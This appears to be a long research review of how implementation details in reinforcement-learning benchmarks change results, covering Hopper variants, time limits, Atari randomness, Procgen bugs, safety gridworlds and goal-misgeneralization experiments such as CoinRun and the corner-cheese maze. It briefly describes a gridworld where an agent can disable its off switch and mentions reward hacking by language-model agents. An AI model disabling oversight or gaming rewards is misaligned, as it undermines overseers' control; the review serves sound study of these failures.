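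### One robot, three Hoppers

Hopper, the one-legged robot from the PPO experiments, has two standard versions. The Gym version rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward, subtracts a small penalty for large forces, and ends the episode if the robot topples. The DeepMind Control version adds a joint to the torso and keeps the reward between 0 and 1 per step. Its episodes always run for 1000 steps, so a robot that falls early can spend the rest of the episode on the floor with no reward.

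Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether algorithms that do well on one version of the Hopper environment also do well on the other. They trained three algorithms with 30 seeds each. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the environment will do. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. The approach recommended by a paper that used only one version could therefore depend on which version it used.

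The missing early termination can't explain why ALM failed on the DeepMind version. Without early termination, an agent that falls doesn't restart and gathers a lot of experience of lying down, so Voelcker and colleagues tested its effect with a third version, the Gym Hopper with early termination switched off. MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM got about as much reward as before. The extra joint and the different reward remain possible causes of ALM's failure, and this experiment did not separate them.

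The algorithms ran with settings from their original papers, all of which used the Gym version. MBPO and ALM still failed after some further tuning. But TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so not all algorithms that learn a model fail there.

Robots with different bodies pose different tasks, but researchers use these tasks to test the same ability, and readers can't tell from the name which differences matter.

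Voelcker and colleagues also tested agents that had no reward to follow. They used DIAYN, an algorithm that trains an agent to learn "skills" different enough for a second network to tell them apart. Its inventors had used the Gym Hopper and reported varied, dynamic movements. When Voelcker and colleagues used the DeepMind version, the robot moved into a distinctive pose and held it. They blame the lack of early termination, because a static pose is easy to recognize and nothing ends the episode when the robot falls into one. This is plausible, but they had also written their own version of DIAYN and used a robot with an extra joint. A test on the Gym Hopper without termination would have been cleaner.

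Many Atari games give the player several lives. Some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, and others wait until the game is over. Ending at a lost life was meant to teach agents to avoid dying, but it can make them play worse. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found both rules in common use and recommended waiting for the end of the game.

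### What happens when time runs out

A time limit can be part of the task, as in a race. More often it is a convenience: the researcher restarts the agent regularly so that it experiences more varied situations. The training code needs to treat these cases differently, because many algorithms estimate the value of one state from the estimated value of the next, which is called bootstrapping. If the limit is only a convenience, the target for the estimate should be

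$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended the episode}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the latest step, $s'$ is the state it led to, $\hat{v}(s')$ is that state's estimated value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A common mistake is to use the first line whenever an episode stops, as if nothing could have followed.

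Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed the consequences in a small grid with a prize of 50 in the top right corner and a prize of 20 in the bottom left. Each move cost 1, staying still was free, and an episode lasted at most three steps. They trained three agents using a table of values instead of a neural network:

- The standard agent treated running out of time as a real ending. It always headed for the nearer prize, even when it couldn't get there in time.
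- The second agent also knew how many steps remained. It went for the nearer prize if it could reach it and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The third agent bootstrapped when time ran out. It headed for the larger prize.

The standard agent's preference comes from how it handles the time limit. A cell next to the large prize is worth 49, the prize minus the 1-point penalty for the move. From a cell one move further away, the target should be $-1+0.99\times 49=47.5$. But a third of the time that move is the last one allowed, and the standard program then uses a target of −1. Its estimate settles at $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 47.5+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-1)=31.3$. The estimate falls by roughly another third with each further cell, so distance soon outweighs the size of the prize. With bootstrapping at the time limit, each further cell lowers the value by only about 1.5.

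Someone studying whether agents prefer near goals or valuable ones could therefore get either answer from the same grid and prizes. This example does not involve networks or their inductive biases.

Mishandled time limits have also affected a published conclusion. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that agents trained on random samples of stored past experience learn badly if they store too much of it. Pardo and colleagues reran one of the 2017 experiments, a grid world with a limit of 200 steps, using 30 seeds. They reproduced the effect, but when they bootstrapped at the time limit, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

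They also trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Telling the agent how much time remained improved its scores on several tasks and also changed its behavior on Hopper. With 300-step episodes, the informed agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance without having to land safely. With no discounting, the uninformed agent sometimes stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright. Both agents had the same reward, but a viewer might describe the informed one as reckless and the uninformed one as cautious.

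The 108,000-frame cap that made the Atari libraries' scores differ also hides a fault in the emulator. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that, without a cap, episodes of BattleZone consistently reached a point where more than 20 hours of random play neither scored nor ended the game. The same happened less often in Yar's Revenge. A single episode like this can ruin a training run. The paper proposes stopping an episode after five minutes without reward.

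### Tasks an agent can solve without looking

The original Atari test environment was deterministic. Every game started in the same state and the same button presses always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of presses. Some of the researchers behind *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* wrote a program called the Brute to do this. It records everything it has tried, replays the best sequence so far and occasionally tries something different.

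Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a well-known algorithm that learns from the screen. They then trained both again with "sticky actions", which make the environment ignore the agent's new choice at random and repeat the previous action:

$$A_t=\begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent has just chosen, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous one, and $\varsigma$ was 0.25. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames.

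| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

On the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN, but not once randomness was added. DQN's scores hardly changed, so it doesn't need determinism to reach them. But those DQN agents had trained with sticky actions, so the result doesn't rule out memorization in a DQN agent trained on the deterministic games. In an earlier experiment with a different algorithm, agents trained without randomness did much worse when tested with a little randomness.

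The kind of randomness also matters. A popular alternative was to start each game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. This has no effect in Freeway. In other games, everything after the start is still deterministic, so programs that memorize action sequences, like the Brute, still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones defeats memorization, but in games like Q*bert it can make a competent player jump off the edge.

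The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge had a less obvious version of this problem. In this cooperative game, each agent controls one soldier in a battle against StarCraft's built-in AI. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applied an algorithm called QMIX to the challenge, listed randomness among the challenge's features because the enemy behaves differently between runs.

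Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether that randomness was enough to matter. They used QMIX and a multi-agent form of PPO to train agents that saw only their own identity number and the current time step, and nothing about the enemy or each other. These agents failed to learn a good policy at all on just four maps. The PPO agents did as well as agents with full information on several of the easier maps, but significantly worse overall.

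Those results mean that a high win rate on the easier maps can't show that agents had learned to respond to the battle, although the sighted agents may have done so. Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, a new version that randomizes the teams and starting positions and gives different kinds of soldier different ranges. With three seeds per map, the blind agents failed on every map, including those where the sighted agents won often.

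A maze experiment with a single layout would have the same weakness, and researchers can easily check for it by testing a blind agent. If the blind agent performs as well as the normal one, they can't conclude that the normal agent recognizes cheese.

### Versions and known defects

Software updates can change an environment without changing its name. *AIR* (2024), another paper on the StarCraft challenge, specifies the exact build of the game it used and warns that results from different builds are not always comparable. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list fixes to a version of the Atari library that runs many games in parallel. That version had not seeded correctly when the seed was 0, a natural choice for a first run, and had not ended episodes after a lost life when the user had asked for that.

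Procgen's maintainers made the opposite choice and left known bugs in place so that published results would stay reproducible. Their official page, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists problems in four of the 16 games:

- In about 7% of Jumper levels, the player starts on top of an obstacle or the goal. The episode ends after one action, nearly always without reward.
- In about 0.5% of Caveflyer levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies whatever it does.
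- In Bigfish, the player can get stuck at the edge of the screen.
- In a small share of Miner levels, the player can't reach the exit or one of the diamonds.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote that they believed more than 99% of levels in each game were solvable, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly 7% of Jumper levels that are unsolvable. Comparisons between two Jumper agents should still be valid, since both face the same broken levels. Absolute success rates are less reliable, because even a perfect player would fail on those levels and an evaluator could mistake this for a capability failure.

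The list doesn't include CoinRun, Maze or Heist, the games used in the best-known goal misgeneralization experiments. That is reassuring about the original games, but alignment researchers rewrite the level generators, and the list doesn't cover their changes. Procgen also has settings for difficulty, backgrounds, artwork and whether the picture stays centred on the player, so naming the game doesn't fully specify the task.

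The clearest documented faults in a small safety environment are in HazardWorld, a 2021 grid world where an agent collects objects while obeying a written rule about dangerous tiles. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found three problems while adapting it for language models.

The first concerned seeds, which the code used to place the agent and the objects but ignored when placing hazards and choosing some details of the rule. Two agents tested with the same seed could therefore face different hazards.

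The second was a typing error. Some rules apply only until a certain event, after which the code should switch the rule off with `self.avoid_obj = None`. The line was written as `self.avoid_obj == None`, which checks whether the rule is off but changes nothing. An agent that obeyed the rule until the event, and then walked on the tiles once it was allowed to, would still be given violations.

The third fault affected rules about keeping a distance. When an agent was told to stay two tiles away from lava, the code counted a violation only if the agent stepped on the lava. This made disobedient agents look safe, while another of the faults made obedient agents look unsafe. Cui and colleagues corrected the code and urged caution about earlier results that depended on the typing error. It is unknown how much those results would change.

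*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a more widely known suite of small safety tests. Each has a reward function and a separate performance function, which measures whether the agent also behaved as its designers wanted. Nobody seems to have published a defect in the suite, although its code repository may record some. This is only weak evidence that the code is sound, because faults tend to surface when someone looks for them or tries to play the environment. When people played 1,000 generated levels of another environment, *Avalon* (2022), they reported problems with 30, and its developers replaced ten. Most of the 30 were just difficult, but two bugs had affected four of them.

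Even without a bug, the gridworlds' results depend on their reward values. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns for several of them. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, earns 45 points of visible reward, while the safe detour earns 43. The performance function gives 35 and 43, so the unsafe route earns two more points of visible reward but has a hidden penalty of ten. The two-point difference appears to come from a penalty of 1 per step. Without that step penalty, both routes would earn the same undiscounted reward, and the test would be underspecified.

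Another gridworld tests whether an agent will disable its off switch. On the direct route, the agent has a 50% chance of freezing and earns 42 points if it doesn't. Taking a detour to press a button prevents freezing and earns 38. If a frozen episode scored zero, pressing the button would earn more on average only when the chance of freezing was above about 10%. So whether a reward-maximizing agent will disable the switch depends on that chance and on how a frozen episode is scored.

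Researchers now give these gridworlds to language models, which requires new code and new choices. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the prompt contains the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but doesn't describe the objective or the rewards. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also hides the safety objective but explains coordinates and how the actions work. If a model behaved well in one setup and badly in the other, the difference in prompts could be the cause.

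## The CoinRun, corner-cheese and keys experiments

Langosco and colleagues used the same network design and PPO settings in all three of their Procgen games, CoinRun, Maze and Heist. They describe the agents' behavior as consistent across several seeds but don't say how many.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The standard game always puts the coin against a wall at the right-hand end, so the researchers could train on it unmodified. For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the player could reach. The trained agent usually ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only if it was in the way. A published CoinRun agent trained by other researchers did the same.

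The paper openly states where the coin was in training. The less prominent rule that touching the coin ends the episode may also matter. In training, the agent hardly ever had the coin behind it, so it had little reason to learn to turn round. When it runs past a coin in the test, it may be pursuing something else, or it may be bad at going back, which would be closer to a capability failure.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent with the original recipe (100,000 levels and 200 million steps) and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.50%. CoinRun levels are long and narrow, so anything that travels from left to right hits many coins by accident.

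The 3.63-point gap is too large to be sampling error with that many levels. It isn't a reliable measure of how strongly the trained agent pursues coins, though, because the agent avoids monsters and lava better than the script does, and so survives to run into more coins by chance.

Armstrong and colleagues work with Aligned AI, a company with a proprietary algorithm for this problem called ACE. ACE compares images from the new levels with images of rewarded moments in training, then proposes two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chooses the coin reward. After another 100,000 steps of training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels and could turn back for it. This was only 1/2000 of its original training, so the agent probably had most of the necessary skills already, which counts against the "bad at going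 back" explanation. However, outsiders can't rebuild ACE from the paper, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline: how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. The same trained agents appear to have done these runs. If so, this is a better comparison than a script, because the agents' skill at dodging monsters cancels out. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have if it were invisible, so seeing the coin changed their behavior.

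The agents may have been slightly attracted to coins, which would lower the misgeneralization rate. But an episode counted as goal misgeneralization only if the agent both missed the coin and reached the end of the level, so the rate would also fall if a coin in an unfamiliar place confused the agent and it died or got stuck. The paper reports how often agents died or got stuck, but only on levels like those in training, so that figure can't distinguish between the two explanations. Counting the coins agents collected when the coins were visible and when they were invisible would.

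Retellings tend to omit this qualification. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes the agent as completely ignoring the coin during testing, and the original paper uses similar words in places. The baseline supports the weaker claim that the agent mostly goes right and the coin makes a small difference.

The evidence on cause is stronger. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and higher shares helped further. Since the researchers changed only the coin's position, this is good evidence that the fixed position was a cause of the failure. The experiment doesn't explain why the network learned to head in a direction instead of toward an object.

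### The wall, the critic and the actor

Every training level ended in a tall wall with the coin beside it, so the agent could have been heading for the wall rather than just going right. The researchers examined the critic and the actor separately to find out.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They caution that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

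To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. If the true rate were below about 97%, the chance of this would be less than 5%. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. They conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies, with the actor moving right and the critic valuing being next to the wall.

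I̶t would be a mistake to picture an agent that wants to stay at the wall and walks away from it.

The critic only predicts reward. In every training level, an agent just left of the wall was about to receive 10 points, so a high estimate there was correct. The space beyond the wall never appeared in training, so the critic had no data for estimating its value. PPO uses the critic only during training, so the actor chooses actions without it in the test.

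The split between actor and critic shows that a trained critic can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. The split arose even though the actor and critic share the convolutional layers that process the image and differ only in the layers on top. It may occur only in algorithms with a separate actor. A DQN agent chooses whichever action has the highest estimated value, so its choices and estimates can't diverge in this way.

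The permeable wall test rules out "go to the wall and stay there". It doesn't distinguish a goal of getting as far right as possible from a habit of pressing right, because pressing right nearly always helped in training until the coin ended the episode. The paper also refers to "the agent" in the singular when describing the test, so the 114 passes probably measure how reliable one agent is, not how many agents would do the same.

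### Cheese in the corner

The maze experiment needed the opposite change. Procgen's Maze puts the cheese in a random place, so Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When tested on the original version, the agents went to the corner.

The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 (the corner itself) to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept heading for the corner even when it was an imperfect guide to where the cheese was.

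It is less surprising if the agents had learned something like "go to the upper right, then look for cheese". That rule collects the cheese in every training level, however large the region is, so training never penalizes it. Enlarging the region would then replace a narrow proxy with a broader one that still works in every training level. Recording where the agents end up when the cheese is far away would help decide between the two readings, because an agent with the narrow proxy should stop in the corner, while one with the broader proxy should search the area around it.

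### The corner result in new code

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is the best test of whether the corner result holds in a rebuilt environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues wrote their own mazes instead of adapting the original ones. David Krueger worked on both papers, so the rebuild isn't fully independent, but it changed a great deal.

| Detail | Original | Rebuild |
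|---|---|---|
| Programming framework for training | PyTorch | JAX |
| Corner with the cheese | Upper right | Upper left |
| Maze size | Varies | Always 13×13 |
| Walls | Kruskal's algorithm, which makes branching corridors | Each cell is a wall with 25% probability |
| What the agent receives | A colour picture | A grid with separate layers for walls, mouse and cheese |
| PPO clipping limit | 0.2 | 0.1 |
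| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Weight on random exploration | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | 5 |

The preference for the corner reappeared with nearly the same network design and length of training. To check that the agents weren't just lost, the researchers scored them with a second reward, never used in training, that gave 1 point for reaching the corner. Agents that did badly at finding moved cheese did well on this measure, and they were competent in levels with the cheese in the corner.

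The most informative change is to the agent's input. In the original, the agent had to pick the cheese out of a picture, so it might have learned to go to the corner because cheese was hard to recognize. In the rebuild, one layer of the grid marks only the cheese's position. The agents still preferred the corner, so the difficulty of seeing cheese can't be the whole explanation. Two quite different programs now support the claim that agents of this kind learn to go to a fixed corner before they learn to follow an object. However, both use PPO and a similar convolutional network, so the claim should be limited to that combination until someone tests others.

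Under domain randomization, the standard method of drawing training levels from a fixed mixture, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. That is much more than the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun. The two games differ in too many ways to say why, though the rebuild's learning rate, which was ten times smaller, is one possible reason. It would be unsafe to generalize from CoinRun that varying a few percent of levels is enough.

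The paper includes a simple proof that a small share may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other levels, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once an agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at this agent. With $\alpha=0.01$, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score no more than failing at random in 1% of levels. The proof shows that training can produce a corner-seeking agent, but whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias, which the proof leaves out.

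The method that led agents to the cheese with only 1% of levels varied chooses levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level $\theta$ and the score of the current policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected score. A corner-seeking agent's regret is high only when the cheese is elsewhere, which is why this method picks out those levels. If training could reduce the worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the agent would be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mixture of levels, at least when it can observe the whole maze.

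Practical versions of this idea store levels where regret seems high and train on them more often. PLR can only replay levels that it has already drawn, while ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels. Some versions worked even with fewer than 1% of levels varied. But when the researchers tested one agent per setting on 122 cheese positions in the same maze, some of these agents still failed to go to the cheese in certain positions.

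With no varied levels at all, ACCEL's success depended on what its edits could change. ACCEL failed in the main experiments, where edits could move the walls or the mouse but not the cheese. It succeeded when edits could also move the cheese. The two versions differ by a few lines of code, and a reader who knew only that a paper "used ACCEL" couldn't predict the result. The paper documents this choice carefully, so the difference is a finding, but with less careful reporting it could easily have become an artifact.

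The wall generator mattered in a similar way. It places walls at random without checking for a path, so about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a method that selects levels with low scores instead of high regret. In most settings, around 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, and its agents did badly everywhere. The regret methods soon discarded unsolvable levels, which have zero regret because no agent could do better. The original generator used Kruskal's algorithm, which connects every part of a maze, so the low-score method might have done less badly with it.

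The clearest example of a detail that changes the learned goal comes from another maze by the same researchers, loosely based on an experiment about colour and shape. In training, the cheese usually lay on a dish, while in the test the two were in different places. The observation had one layer for the cheese and six identical layers for the dish, because they wanted to make the dish easier to learn. With six dish layers, domain randomization produced dish-seeking agents when fewer than about 1% of levels separated the objects. With one layer for each object, agents were fairly robust even when few levels separated them. The reward, maze and task were the same in both versions, so reporting that agents prefer dishes to cheese without mentioning the layers would be reporting an artifact.

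### Keys, chests and the inventory

In the keys experiment, Langosco and colleagues turned Heist into a maze of keys and chests. The player picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key. Each opened chest uses up one key and earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

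The paper also shows that the agents earned much less reward in the test levels. This is weaker evidence than the detours, because chests are rarer there and take longer to find, even for an agent with the right goal. However, a short detour for a second key can be worthwhile if it speeds up the next chest, because future rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. One therefore has to know the best route to say that an agent collects too many keys.

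The rebuild by Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed both problems. Their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. They found the best possible score in each level by checking 21,600 orders of collection. The original result held up in the new code. Agents trained with domain randomization over-collected keys when fewer than about 10% of training levels had plentiful keys, as measured by their scores and the number of keys they carried.

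The regret methods were less reliable here. Outside a toy environment, nobody can compute the best possible score, so the practical version uses the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that level. When chests are rare, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so the program underestimates the agent's regret and selects too few of the levels that would correct it. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization with this estimate, but did well with the exact best score.

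In the original experiment, the game displayed keys the agent already had as icons in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those icons while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues inherited this display from Procgen's Heist game. Procgen's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, describes Heist as showing all the keys in the player's possession.

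The agent's pursuit of the inventory icons certainly depends on the rendering. Another competent builder could have shown the inventory as a number or left it off the picture, and the agent would have had no icons to chase. But the broad finding, that agents trained when keys are scarce value them too highly, doesn't depend on the icons. In the rebuild, held keys have their own layer, separate from the layer for keys in the maze, so a held key never appears in the agent's input as a key to be collected. Agents still over-collected keys there.

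The agent's movement toward the icons is an artifact of the display, but I think it is also evidence about a real tendency in that network. An agent that understood keys as tools for opening chests would have no use for a picture of a key it already held, while one that approached anything resembling a key would behave as this agent did. Chests were everywhere in training, so the agent probably spent most keys soon after finding them and had little chance to learn that the icons were out of reach. On this reading, the display accidentally tested whether the agent had learned to "get keys" or to "go to key-shaped images", and its behavior fits the second.

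The evidence is weak because the paper reports only that this happened occasionally and gives no count. An easy further test would be to move the icons to another corner after training. If the agent followed them, the icons would be its target. If it still went to the top right, something else would explain the behavior, perhaps how the agent acts when it can't find a chest.

### An agent that gets stuck

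Stuck agents, such as one pressed against the edge of a maze beneath an icon, are hard to classify. A case from a different environment shows how they can be misclassified.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which uses PPO to train a decision tree in place of the actor network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can read the rule it has learned. The paper applies SYMPOL to DistShift, a small grid with a goal in the top right corner and lava in the way. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training.

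The tree solved the task, but its rule had little to do with the goal. It kept an empty space on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and it avoided stepping into lava but had no way to get around it. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. They describe this as goal misgeneralization, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) repeats the case with the same label.

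The label doesn't fit the definition that the paper cites from Langosco and colleagues, which requires an agent to keep acting capably towards some other goal. In their CoinRun experiment, they counted agents that died or got stuck as capability failures, and their grid-world example of a capability failure is also a policy that gets stuck. Their formal test distinguishes goal-seeking agents from devices, which are fixed tables, and a small tree that maps a three-by-three view to a move is very nearly a device. Nobody seems to have run that test on DistShift, but it would be odd if the stuck agent qualified as goal-seeking.

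DistShift also lacks the varied training that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary, so the agent may only have learned a route that breaks when the layout changes. In their conference slides, they illustrate a capability failure differently, by corrupting a capable agent's vision, but in both cases the agent can no longer get anywhere useful.

Almost any behavior maximizes some reward if the choice of reward is free, so saying that the agent's goal was to follow the wall does little to show that it had a goal. Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as following a policy that is near-optimal for the true reward in training, and near-optimal for some different reward in both training and test. Any policy is optimal for a reward that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what that policy would do. Read literally, the definition therefore covers every capability failure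 in an agent that did well in training. The comparison with devices is meant to exclude such cases.

The researchers retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava in random places, and the new tree solved the varied levels. This doesn't show that the label was right, since more varied training can repair either kind of failure. The case is useful whatever the label, because a person could see from the original tree, before any test, that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. To support the stronger claim, one could move the goal and clear the lava out of the way. If the agent then walked to the old corner from many starting points and stayed there, it would be pursuing the wrong place, not merely lacking rules for the new layout.

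## Colour or shape: one maze experiment built three ways

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random in each maze so that location couldn't help the agent choose its goal. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually went to the gem, which matched its old goal in colour but not in shape.

Two groups have since built their own versions. In one, the same agents seemed to follow colour or shape depending on which colour the experimenters chose for the test line. In the other, agents followed shape more than colour. This is probably the best-documented case of a toy alignment result that changed when someone rebuilt the experiment.

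### The yellow gem and the red line

The agent took the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. The sampling error is about six points either way, so the agent clearly favoured the gem.

Langosco and colleagues left out episodes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. That is sensible, because the maze generator leaves only one route between any two squares. They don't mention leaving out episodes in which the agent had to pass through the gem to reach the line. Keeping those episodes would understate a preference for lines, but it could hardly produce a figure of 89%.

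Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that taking the yellow gem is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. A designer who wanted yellow things would be satisfied. The claim that misgeneralization can occur is therefore easy to support, since whichever object the agent takes, some designer would have wanted the other. The claim that the agent generalized in a particular direction, by colour rather than shape, is more informative.

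A ready explanation for that direction was that a pixel's colour is already in the agent's input, whereas the network has to learn to recognize a shape from several pixels together.

### Objects too small to see

Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek began their study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, with the original code. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64×64 for the agent. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and in the largest, each shrunken square was two or three pixels wide, so a thin object could vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

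Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak for this reason. A rough calculation shows how much of it poor visibility could explain. Imagine an agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random when it can see both or neither. Its chance of taking the gem is

$$P(\text{gem})=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-0.5)=0.65$$

where 0.8 and 0.5 are the shares of levels in which the gem and the line are visible. Visibility alone would therefore raise the gem's share from 50% to 65%, which is well short of 89%. An agent that took the gem whenever it could see it, and picked at random when it could see neither object, would reach 80% to 90%, depending on how often both objects vanish together. So the original agent probably did prefer the gem, about as strongly as the pictures allowed.

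Shrinking the picture also damaged the comparison in a way this calculation doesn't include. In large mazes, the objects that remained visible were only one to four coloured pixels. A one-pixel line and a one-pixel gem have the same shape, so the agent could tell them apart only by colour.

Two smaller flaws should have had the opposite effect, making the gem less attractive relative to the red line. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it, but the agent still took the gem.

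Ramanauskas and Şimşek then simplified the environment. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, each with red, green and blue either fully on or fully off. They fixed the maze at 5×5 squares, which made the shapes visible in the agent's picture. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The test episode ended when the agent touched either object. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, mainly because the agents needed much less experience.

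The first agent trained in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* took the yellow gem over the red line 81% of the time, according to a post by Ramanauskas that summarizes the paper. The paper treats 80% as a full preference because an agent tested with a yellow line and an invisible second object stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time, by accident.

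### The same agents with a green line

Because each run now took little compute, Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. They measured each agent's competence by the average length of its test episodes. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

Most of the 100 agents competently took a yellow gem over a red line, and several had no preference. The narrow finding held with new artwork, a different maze and many new seeds.

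Then the experimenters made the test line green. Many of the same agents now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. Ramanauskas's post highlights two fully competent agents, named after their seeds. Agent-3016 took the green line, and Agent-3472 took the gem. When the line was blue, every agent preferred the gem, and some became less competent.

The agents were identical in all three tests. An experimenter who used only red lines would report that agents follow colour, while one who used only green lines would report that many follow shape, depending on the seed. The original paper states that its test line was red, so its description of what the agent did is sound. But the broader claim, that such agents generalize by colour rather than shape, doesn't specify the line's colour. As evidence for that claim, the result is an implementation artifact, because another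 competent builder could easily have picked green.

### What each colour channel contains

The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel has full red, full green and no blue. With the redrawn objects, the values are:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
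| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

Suppose the background is black (0 in every channel) and an agent has learned to find the yellow line using only the green channel. This works perfectly in training. When the test uses a red line, the line has a green value of 0 and disappears into the background, while the gem stands out at 255. The agent goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour.

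In the test with the green line, both objects have a value of 255 in the green channel and differ only in shape. If the agent has learned anything about the shape of its goal, it goes to the line. The observer now concludes that the agent prefers shape.

An agent that learned to use only the red channel would do the opposite, choosing the red line over the gem and the gem over the green line. Neither agent can see the blue line, so both choose the gem when the line is blue. The two agents would be indistinguishable during training, and which one a researcher gets depends on the seed.

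Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain their results this way, but the explanation is incomplete. A channel can hide a line from an agent, but it can't make the agent prefer a line to an equally bright gem. In the example, shape had to determine that preference.

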